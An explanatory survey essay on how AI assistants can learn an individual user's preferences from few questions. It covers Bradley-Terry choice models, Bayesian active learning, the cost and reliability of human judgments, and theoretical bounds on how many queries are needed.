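# Learning One Person's Preferences from Few Interactions

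## What does it mean to learn one person's preferences?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a particular person wants, usually by asking questions, so that someone or something else can act well for them. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists have studied it for about eighty years, and it now matters for AI assistants, which serve very many people who want different things. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two users ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants clinical precision, anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols. The other is a patient with no medical background who wants plain, practical advice. An answer that suits one would hinder the other, and neither is likely to say which kind they want unless asked.

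The assistant could guess, but it would be right only about the more common kind of user. To do better, it needs evidence about the individual, who will probably answer just a few questions. Sample efficiency is how much the assistant learns from each answer.

### Utilities and comparisons

Most work on the problem assumes that the person has a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. The system cannot see these numbers and must infer them. People don't need to think in numbers for this assumption to hold. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) cites a theorem from the 1950s that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if they had a utility function. One condition is that a person who ranks x above y does not also rank y above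 x.

People find it hard to state their utilities outright, so the usual instrument is the preference query, a question that shows the user two or more options and asks which is better. Replies to such questions contain errors. A choice model is therefore needed to link utilities to the choices a person actually makes, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. In this model the chance that a person prefers option A to option B is

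P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) and u(B) are the two utilities. If they are equal, the choice is a coin flip. With a difference of 1 the person picks the better option 73% of the time, with a difference of 2, 88%, and with a difference of 4, 98%. Errors are common between close options and rare between distant ones. Only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a user likes both options or detests both.

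One can derive the formula by assuming that random noise disturbs each utility at the moment of choice and that the person takes whichever option then looks better. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, noise with a Gumbel distribution gives the Bradley-Terry model, while bell-curve noise gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. Real choices can depart from both models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute catches their attention in each comparison. No assignment of utilities fits such a cycle, so both models treat it as error.

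### One question, worked through

Suppose an assistant needs to know a single thing about a user: whether they want short answers or long ones. What the system believes before the user has answered anything is its prior. Let the prior here be even odds. The assistant shows a short and a long version of an answer and asks which is better, and the reply reflects the user's true wish 80% of the time. (In the Bradley-Terry model this corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.4.)

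The user picks the short version. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief, called the posterior, by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this reply if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that the results add up to one. For "wants short answers" the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for "wants long answers" it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. After rescaling, the probability that the user wants short answers is 80%. This posterior becomes the prior for the next question. If the user picks the short version again, the products are 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, and the probability rises to about 94%. If the user picks the long version instead, the two replies cancel and the probability falls back to 50%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the user misreads the question the same way twice, the second reply adds no evidence.

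Entropy measures how uncertain the system still is, in bits. For a yes-or-no matter with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 at certainty. At 80% it is 0.72 bits, so the first reply removed about 0.28 bits. A perfectly reliable reply would have removed the whole bit; an error rate of one in five costs nearly three quarters of it.

A system choosing a question does not yet know the reply, so it averages the fall in uncertainty over the possible replies, weighted by their probability. This average is the expected information gain. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) places the idea within Bayesian experimental design, which dates back to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in the 1950s. For the first question the average is again 0.28 bits, because either reply moves the belief equally far. The second question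 has a smaller expected gain. The user has a 68% chance of repeating the first reply, which would leave 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and a 32% chance of contradicting it, which would return the uncertainty to one bit. The average is 0.54 bits, compared with 0.72 before the second question, so the expected gain is only 0.18. A single answer can therefore leave the system less certain, although answers reduce uncertainty on average. Information gain measures only the change in what the system knows. How much an answer improves the system's later actions is a separate quantity, called the value of information.

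### Cold start and active learning

The flat prior in the example is a simple version of cold start, where the system has no data from the user. This happens with new users, but Bose and colleagues point out that it also happens with existing users whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier conversations didn't cover. The same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, so a long record of their mathematics preferences is little help in predicting what they want in biology.

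With so few answers available, the choice of questions matters. In active learning, the system chooses each question based on the answers so far, rather than passively receiving its data as in most machine learning. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, studied active learning with a single user, who answers a fixed number of questions by picking a favourite from a small set. One strategy they tested always asks the question expected to most reduce entropy, a measure of the system's uncertainty about the user's preferences.

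*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gives a useful way to calculate that fall. The method starts with the entropy of the reply as the system now predicts it, then subtracts the average entropy the reply would still have if the system knew the user's preferences. In the example this gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, the same figure as before, and the system doesn't have to compute a new posterior for every possible reply.

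The subtraction also favors questions whose replies are uncertain because the system doesn't know the user's preferences. Rashid, Albert and colleagues observed in *Getting to Know You* (2002) that asking a new user of a food recommender about vanilla ice cream is a poor idea, because most people like it. The reply is predictable, so the first term is close to zero. A question that the user answers at random is also uninformative. The reply is as unpredictable as it can be, but it would stay so even if the system knew the user perfectly, so the two terms cancel.

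### How this differs from ordinary training

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, developers collect labelled examples in advance and pool them. It hardly matters who labelled which photograph as a cat, because everyone is reporting the same fact and their mistakes tend to average out. But a system learning one person's taste may have no data on that person until they start using it, and other users' answers are useful only to the extent that their tastes are similar.

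Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, comes closer because it uses preference queries. Annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores responses, so that its Bradley-Terry probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible, and they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. But the ordinary version fits one reward model to everybody. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, explain that when one user prefers a formal response and another a casual one, the two responses end up with nearly equal scores and the model serves neither user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if annotators split evenly, the best-fitting difference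 in scores is zero. If 70% choose the formal response, the difference is about 0.85, and a system that picks the higher score gives the formal response to everyone, including the 30% who chose the casual one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the pooled score reflects an aggregation rule that nobody chose explicitly, and that this rule depends on how developers sample the comparisons and which loss function they use. The score is therefore not a neutral summary of what people want. Developers also can't easily separate the different preferences afterwards. According to a result reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise comparisons from differing annotators do not determine the mix of preferences behind them, and recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses.

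The personal version requires only a small mathematical change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each type of person a separate reward function, which a model must infer from a few comparisons. But each person supplies little data. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models.

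### From gambles to language models

The study of individual utilities is much older than these systems. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure utility from choices between gambles. Moscati gives an example in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. A person's utility is set at 0 for $500 and 1 for $1,000. If the person is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 otherwise, then their utility for $600 is 0.6.

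Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, tried this at Harvard from February to May 1949. Ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen accepted or refused small bets on dice. Mosteller and Nogee expected inconsistent choices. Thurstone had found in the 1920s that a person who repeatedly compares the same two lights will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other. They used his probabilistic approach to define indifference in a way they could measure. The simpler gambles yielded seven points on the utility curve for money.

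Consultants and doctors later used such methods in practice. The engineer Ronald Howard coined the term "decision analysis" in 1966. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) describes the discipline as using formal models of rational choice to help people decide better while allowing for the limits of human judgment. In medicine, an analyst might ask a patient whether they would take a pill that cures a condition with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death, then vary the probability until the patient's answer changed. That gave the utility of one outcome. A prenatal testing decision analysed in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) had more than 70 outcomes, and practitioners often used a single "universal" utility function for all patients instead. One result was a recommendation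 to test every pregnant woman over 35.

Chajewska and colleagues proposed learning only enough of a patient's utility function to make a recommendation. Their system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can learn from a database of earlier patients. It then asks the patient whichever question should most improve the decision, and stops once the expected loss from acting on the information it has is small enough.

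This method looks only one question ahead. Sometimes no single answer would change the recommendation but two together would, and a system that judges each question alone will then never ask the first. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, therefore treated the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem with a hidden state, which here is the user's fixed utility function. At each step the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty and brings a noisy reply, or makes its final decision, whose value depends on the utility function. The system updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each reply. The problem is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and questions, so Boutilier used approximations. Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*,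 later described a "preference bottleneck" in AI, because preferences vary from user to user far more than the other parts of a decision problem do.

Recommender systems ran into the same bottleneck with real customers. The term "cold start" was in use there by 2002, when Schein, Popescul and colleagues published *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*. In the same year, Rashid and colleagues tested ways to choose which films a newcomer to the MovieLens site should rate first. Picking the films with the highest entropy, those that divided opinion most, failed badly because it ignored the chance that the user hadn't seen them. Two pilot users each had to look through several hundred titles to find ten they had seen. In a live trial with 351 newcomers, those who completed the sign-up needed an average of 1.9 pages of ten films when the site showed popular titles, compared with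 7.0 pages under its existing, mostly random method. (The second group had declined the experimental methods, so the comparison is rough.) GroupLens, the laboratory behind the site, reports in *onboarding new users in recommender systems* that it later let newcomers pick whole groups of films. This took less than half the time of rating 15 films one by one, but made predictions slightly less accurate.

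An assistant built on a language model can vary the detail, tone, rigour and assumed background of anything it writes, rather than choosing from a catalogue of items. Bose and colleagues adopt the hidden-state formulation and define the hidden state as a profile of such criteria. Their system works with 15 criteria for each task and may ask about five of them, while the simulated users in their tests care about only two to four on average. Asking about five criteria at random would find about a third of those the user cares about.

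## Why is a person slower and costlier to learn from than a dataset?

Bose and colleagues' system asks about five questions, whereas developers train ordinary reward models on thousands of comparisons between pairs of responses. Suppose a reward model needs 10,000 comparisons and each one takes 20 seconds. A single user would need about 56 hours, or seven working days, to make them all. A hundred annotators sharing the work could finish in 33 minutes. Studies of personalization typically allow between 5 and 50 answers per person, and this reward model would need 200 to 2,000 times as many.

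### Time and money per answer

The 20 seconds is an assumption, and the true figure depends mostly on how much the person has to look at. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that speed, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

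Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had cut the human interaction required about a thousandfold. They priced five hours of labour at about $36, using the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns. That is reasonable when anyone can do the labelling, but an assistant learning one user's taste needs that user to answer.

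Text also takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, two 50-word responses take 25 seconds to read and two 200-word responses take 100 seconds, not counting the time to decide which is better.

The best-known dataset of individual preferences over AI responses is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. Participants then talked to language models on topics of their choice and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly to avoid tiring people. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person. The whole task took 70 minutes on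 average at £9 an hour, so each participant cost about £10.50, and each rating took about a minute and a half, including the survey and the time spent writing prompts.

Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of these people to compare four models. This time the task took 52 minutes at £12 an hour and produced about 128 judgments per person, or one every 24 seconds. Many of those judgments concern the same four conversations, so they provide far fewer than 128 separate pieces of evidence. At the same rate of pay, the 56 hours would cost £667 per user.

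Some newer datasets hold even less per person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like responses that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants assembled a profile from their ChatGPT history, then compared pairs of responses to questions they had really asked. The researchers paid for roughly 30 minutes per person and collected 821 usable judgments from 87 people, fewer than ten each on average.

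### One bit at most, one answer at a time

A user's choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Many other kinds of training data carry more. A label that sorts a photograph into one of 1,000 categories carries up to 10 bits. A language model trained on ordinary text learns from every word, and each word is one of tens of thousands of possibilities, although most are fairly predictable and so carry much less information than the maximum. A user can supply more per question by ranking several options. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them gives up to 4.6 bits, but the user has to read all four.

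In active learning, the answers also have to come one after another, because the system needs each answer to choose the next question. The delay between questions may be only the time it takes to compute the next one, or it may be a day if the assistant asks one question per conversation. Annotators can label a fixed dataset in any order, so a developer can speed up the work by hiring more of them.

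One way to avoid the wait is to fix all the questions at the start, as *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) does for an image generator. Its method has no answers yet, so it treats every option in a question as equally likely to be chosen and picks the set of questions that should be most informative on that assumption. In tests with artificial users, and with a language model standing in for a person, it needed fewer questions than random selection did. But early answers can't change later questions, so if the first reply shows that the user dislikes watercolours, the remaining comparisons between watercolours are mostly wasted.

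Christiano and colleagues had a more serious version of the problem, because their programs kept changing as they learned. In a test with computer-generated answers, they asked all the questions at the start of training. The results were poor because the learned reward covered only part of what mattered for the program's later behaviour. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

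### Why other people's answers don't simply add up

Christiano and colleagues could use several contractors because each received the same short description of what the robot or game-playing program was supposed to do. Even then, training on the contractors' answers for the Atari games often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer computer-generated answers. The researchers listed disagreement between contractors as one possible reason.

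No single description of personal taste fits everyone. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer a formal response to a casual one. Data from a thousand strangers can establish that figure precisely, which reduces the uncertainty about a new user's preference from one bit to 0.88, but data from a million strangers would reduce it no further. The remaining information has to come from the user, or from knowing which strangers resemble them.

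The practical benefit of learning each person's own preferences, beyond those people share, is less clear. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared a language model trained on all participants' pooled PRISM ratings with one that also learned a separate code for each participant. When participants saw one response from each of four models, they picked the personalized model's response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the untuned model's 22.0%, and the response from a model given a written description of the user 17.7%. After full conversations, the personalized and pooled models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first, and their ratings differed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

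So most of the improvement came from tastes that participants shared. For example, they preferred longer responses, and each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. People may still differ considerably. The personalized model had fewer than 50 ratings from each person, spread over whatever topics that person raised, which may be too few to find the differences.

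### Do people tire?

Most of the evidence on long series of questions comes from discrete choice experiments, in which respondents repeatedly pick the best of several hypothetical options. Economists use them to estimate, for instance, what people would pay for a faster train. They measure the quality of answers with a scale factor that multiplies the utilities in the choice model. If two options differ in utility by 2, a person picks the better one 88% of the time at a scale of 1 and 73% of the time at a scale of one half. Fatigue should make the scale fall as the survey goes on.

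In a 1994 study by the transport researchers Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, people's answers became less consistent as they made up to 16 choices, and this result became the standard reason to keep surveys short. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) looked for the same decline in several surveys of up to 16 choices, conducted in different countries. These surveys randomized the question order, so the effect of a run of hard questions at the end couldn't be mistaken for fatigue. The paper found no clear decline in consistency in any of them.

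The earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review had mixed results. Several found that answers became more consistent over the first six to ten questions and less consistent afterwards, and an experiment with 96 questions found a similar rise and fall. In one 16-question survey, the last answer was the most reliable. Another study found that quality declined among people who answered online but not among those who answered by post, which is a slight concern for anyone designing an AI assistant. More recently, *Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments* (Jiang, Penn and Hu, 2025) found no significant learning or fatigue in three datasets, whether the choices were real or hypothetical.

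An average can hide differences between respondents. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) analysed choices about which rare fish to protect in an Irish lake catchment, using a model that allowed the pattern of answers to differ between respondents. About two thirds answered in the same way throughout. Most of the others changed early on, apparently while working out what they wanted, and again towards the end, apparently because they were tired.

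*Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, cites some evidence that people make more errors and drop out more often as the number of survey questions approaches or exceeds 20, although the extra errors do not necessarily bias the estimates. It also notes that the first few answers may be unusually noisy, and suggests practice questions.

I would put it to a designer that fatigue is not the main obstacle below about 16 questions.

 

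The opposite problem is a bigger concern for a system that can ask only five questions, because it collects all its answers while some users are still working out what they want. These respondents had also agreed to take a survey, whereas someone who opened an assistant to get a task done may stop answering. Deciding whether a question is worth that risk requires a separate calculation.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

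Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same thing again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of this for judgments of AI responses. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). The figure was 74% for the 46 comparisons where they had originally called one response "much better", and 59% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance.

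The 68% agreement implies an error rate of roughly 20%, assuming each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with the same probability q each time, independently. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. The earlier worked example also assumed 80% reliability, and its first reply gave 0.28 bits. On the same assumptions, a "much better" judgment gives about 0.38 bits and a "slightly better" one about 0.13.

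People repeat their choices at similar rates outside AI. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who faced the same choice between gambles again chose the same way 70.8% of the time, even though the experimenters had picked gambles that participants valued almost equally. The paper notes that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such research. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports a lower figure, 57.9%, for a question that offered two treatment packages and the option of refusing both, which leaves more room for repeated answers to differ.

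People also give inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Some of this may come from how the ratings were collected, since participants moved a slider without seeing the number, and a response can look better or worse depending on what appears beside it.

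People also contradict themselves in less than three days. In PRISM-X, participants ranked four conversations and rated each one during the same assessment. Kirk and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. A system that predicts a person's choices can't be expected to match them much more often than the person's own answers match each other.

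### Preferences that form during the answer

People may answer inconsistently because they have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a preference reversal, for example, people choose A over B but then rate B higher. The political scientist Philip Converse had reported in 1964 that people's answers on some political issues, given months apart, were so weakly related that many people seemed to have no opinion at all.

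Query theory, proposed by the psychologist Eric Johnson and colleagues, is one possible account of how people construct preferences. According to the theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, and the early ones bring up more reasons than the later ones. It was first applied to the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to demand more for an object than buyers will pay. Sellers think first about the object's advantages, while buyers think first about reasons not to spend the money. When experimenters reversed the order, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared. If this is right, the wording of a preference query or an irrelevant extra option can change the preference the query is supposed to measure.

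However, stable preferences also produce unstable choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes fixed utilities, yet it predicts that a person comparing the same two options twice will give the same answer only 61% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, and 79% if they differ by 2. The retest figures for AI responses mostly fall within this range, as we would expect from someone with fixed tastes choosing between fairly similar responses. The gamble experiment also supports this interpretation, since individual choices often flipped but the values at which people were indifferent showed no overall shift.

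Retests alone therefore can't settle the matter. A better test is whether answers change systematically with things that shouldn't matter, such as wording. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This suggests that wording affects ratings, but the dataset has no repeats with identical wording, so we can't tell how many of those gaps would have appeared anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one.

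The dispute matters because it affects what a system can learn by asking more questions. If errors are independent and the preference is fixed, repeating the question improves accuracy. When each answer is 80% reliable, the majority of three is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94% of the time. If the question's wording produces the preference, asking again in the same words gives a better estimate of how this user responds to that wording. Varying the wording and order, or asking in the situation where the system will use the answer, would work better. If the user has no preference, further questions waste time, and a "don't mind" button is more useful.

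More hopefully, people may arrive at stable preferences through practice and repetition, an idea Campbell and colleagues discuss as the economist Charles Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis". If so, later answers are better evidence than early ones, and a system should give them more weight. The hypothesis fits the third of their respondents who changed during the survey better than the two thirds who didn't.

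General preferences seem to last longer than particular judgments. Kirk and colleagues showed participants each participant's own description of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier, and 92% agreed that it still fitted, even though daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. The 92% may overstate how stable their preferences were, because agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs, mostly in small ways. Still, the result suggests that an assistant may be able to keep a user's broad wishes for years, while treating any single choice between two responses as weak evidence.

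## How many answers are needed in principle?

Information theory gives a minimum number of answers needed to learn a preference. Suppose a user has one favourite among 1,024 options, all equally likely at the start. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. Each choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so no method can identify the favourite with certainty in fewer than 10 answers on average. Ten are enough if the user never makes a mistake and every question halves the remaining options, first to 512, then to 256, until one is left.

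Mistakes quickly raise the number of answers needed. If answers are 80% reliable, as in the earlier example, each gives at most 0.278 bits, so the minimum becomes 10 / 0.278, or about 36.

### Searching with unreliable answers

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how close a real method can come to this minimum. Their result applies to options in a known order, such as 1,024 versions of a response from shortest to longest. The system shows one version and asks whether the user wants something longer. If each reply is wrong with probability p, and the system may end up at the wrong option with probability δ, the number of questions for a long list is about

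(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

where n is the number of options and I(p) = 1 − H(p) is the most information one reply can carry. The first term is the cost of locating the option and the second is the cost of making sure. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 they come to 34 and 7, so about 41 questions. The formula becomes exact only as the list grows very long. For 1,024 options, Gu and Xu cite a method from 1974 that never needs more than about 59 on average.

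The system can cope with errors by repeating each of the ten questions and taking the majority answer. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would have to ask each one 15 times, or 150 questions in total. If it instead moves on as soon as one reply leads the other by four, it needs about 66 questions on average. The 1974 method keeps a probability for every option instead of deciding each question before moving on. It asks about the point that divides the total probability in half, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities on one side and lower them on the other. A wrong reply therefore adds a few questions but never eliminates the person's favourite option.

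A constant 80% is optimistic, though, because people make more mistakes as the options get closer to what they want. At 55% accuracy a reply carries only 0.007 bits, so 10 bits would take about 1,400 replies. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, therefore looked for an option near the target instead of the exact one. In the example, the system might accept any length at which the user would ask for something longer between 30% and 70% of the time. The main term in their bound is then about 84 questions, the same as if every reply were right 70% of the time. The last few steps towards the exact favourite take the most questions and would make the least noticeable difference to the user.

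### Why questions rarely halve the field

All of these methods rely on the options having an order. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, pointed out that without an order, there may be no question that halves the remaining options. Suppose the 1,024 options are paintings and the system has no information about how they relate. It could ask whether the favourite is among a particular 512, but the user would have to look at hundreds of paintings to answer. Comparing two paintings eliminates only the one the user likes less, so even a user who never errs has to make 1,023 comparisons.

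Errors also increase the number of comparisons needed. In *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that the number of noisy comparisons needed to find the best of n unrelated options grows in proportion to n, not to its logarithm. If each answer is 80% accurate and the final result may be wrong 5% of the time, the main term for 1,024 options is about 3,700 comparisons, roughly a hundred times the minimum of 36. The number is so large because any of the paintings could be the favourite, and the system needs several comparisons to rule out each one.

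Nowak also gave conditions under which nearly halving questions do exist. Suppose most of the remaining hypotheses about a user predict "yes" to one question and most predict "no" to another, and the system can get from the first question to the second in small steps, each changing the predictions of only a few hypotheses. Some question along the way must then split the hypotheses almost evenly. Recipes that vary gradually in spiciness allow such steps, but a set of unrelated paintings doesn't. In the most favourable case, Nowak's theorem guarantees that 18 error-free answers are enough to identify the correct hypothesis among 1,024.

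### Ranking items that have a few features

Most real options lie between these extremes. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of an eye test. Millions of lens prescriptions are possible, but a patient can find a good one by answering a handful of "better or worse?" questions, because the examiner understands how prescriptions relate to one another.

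In one model, each item is a known point in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. The user's ideal is also a point in this space, and the user prefers items closer to it. With two features, the space is a plane, and the user's choice between items A and B shows which side of the line midway between them the ideal lies on. The lines for all the pairs divide the plane into regions, and each region corresponds to one complete ranking of the items.

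There are far fewer regions than conceivable rankings. A hundred items can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, so ranking them without assuming any structure takes at least 525 comparisons. On a two-feature map, only about 12 million of those orders are possible, and the minimum falls to 24. In general, the minimum for n items and d features grows roughly as 2d log₂ n.

Jamieson and Nowak found a simple method that stays within a constant factor of this minimum on average. It goes through the items in random order and asks the user to compare a pair only if earlier answers don't already imply the result. As the user answers, the region that contains the ideal shrinks, and most new comparisons have only one possible answer. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 features, the method never needed more than twice the minimum. Choosing questions at random is much less efficient. A system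 would have to ask at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible questions to have even a 50% chance of determining the ranking on a two-feature map.

These are averages over all possible rankings. Some arrangements of items require at least n − 1 questions even with two features. The basic method also assumes error-free answers. Because one person may repeat the same mistake when asked again, Jamieson and Nowak handle errors by comparing both items with others that probably rank between them and taking a vote.

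### Estimating how much each feature matters

A shop may only need to rank a fixed list, but an assistant that writes new responses has to predict what the user will think of options nobody has seen. To do that, it needs to know the user's ideal point or how much weight the user gives each feature.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, proved a limit on how fast any system can locate an ideal point, whatever questions it chooses. After i answers, the mean squared error is at least

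d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

so each halving of this limit on the typical distance from the true point takes another d answers. With 20 features and no prior knowledge beyond the range of each, five answers can't reduce the typical error by more than about 30%.

That limit allows every answer to carry a full bit, but with realistic noise the error usually falls more slowly. In the classical setting, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its d features, and a developer fixes n comparisons in advance. The best achievable squared error in predicted utility differences is then proportional to d/n. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the comparisons needed for the same error, and halving the typical error requires four times as many comparisons.

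But people may care about only a few of the features. Someone choosing a phone might look at price, camera and design and ignore everything else. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, showed that if only k of the d weights differ from zero, the best achievable rate improves to

(k/n) log(d/k)

with a natural logarithm. Take d = 1,000 and k = 5. The classical rate is 1,000/n, while the new one is 5 × 5.3 / n, or about 26.5/n. If the constants were equal, the same accuracy would take about 38 times fewer comparisons.

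This doesn't mean that 27 answers would be enough. There are about 8 trillion ways to pick five features out of 1,000. If all are equally likely, finding the right five takes 43 bits, which means at least 43 error-free answers or about 154 at 80% accuracy. The constants are also large. In one simple Bradley-Terry case, with utility differences of at most 1, the proven bound multiplies the rate by roughly 1,300. Guaranteeing a squared error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would then take more than 350,000 comparisons. Worst-case guarantees are usually very pessimistic, but the factor of 38 is a ratio between two rates and a poor guide to how many questions a particular user would face.

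The result assumes that the features are known and fixed, utility is linear in them, errors are independent, and most weights are exactly zero. The method that achieves the best rate must try every possible set of k features, which is impractical. A standard substitute adds a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Its rate is close to the best, at (k/n) log d, provided that the features in the comparisons don't overlap too much. With this substitute, the factor of 38 in the example falls to about 29.

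Yao and colleagues tried the penalty on reward models built from small language models. When they trained the whole model, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, for example from 66.8% to 67.7% on one dataset. They reported the best of many penalty strengths, which slightly inflates the result. When they trained only the final layer, accuracy rose by at least 3%. That layer had 2,048 features, and the penalty kept about 92 of them with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200. With those values of k, the theory predicts a saving of five to seven times, not 38. The data also pooled many annotators, so the experiments don't show whether an individual's preferences are sparser than a crowd's, as the phone example suggests they might be.

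### Features learned from other users

A system could learn the features from other people's answers. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asked when this is possible. In Kang's model, every response has a few hidden features that are the same for everybody, and each user has their own weights for them. The system learns the features and every user's weights together, from the choices of a fixed group of users who keep coming back.

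Kang measures success by regret, the utility a user loses when the system's top choice isn't the best response for them. Regret is bounded if the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, so mistakes eventually become very rare. For a dataset collected in advance, the corresponding goal is logarithmic sample complexity, which means that reducing the expected regret tenfold takes a fixed number of extra comparisons rather than ten times as many.

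The key condition is that users differ enough for their weights, taken together, to cover every direction in the hidden features that could change which response is best. If everyone who likes detailed answers also liked technical vocabulary in the same proportion, the system could learn from their choices how much they like the combination, but not how much they like each feature separately. It is sufficient for the users to have at least as many independent patterns of weights as there are hidden features. With ten features, meeting this condition takes at least ten users.

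With enough diversity, any mistaken model of the features that would lead to bad recommendations also mispredicts some users' choices by a definite amount. The chance that such a model still fits the data best falls exponentially as answers accumulate, so the sum of these chances over all future rounds is finite and regret is bounded. The same exponential fall gives the logarithmic result for fixed datasets. Without diversity, two models can predict almost the same choices from every user and still recommend different responses. The system can't tell them apart quickly enough, and Kang proves that for a broad class of methods, total regret must then grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

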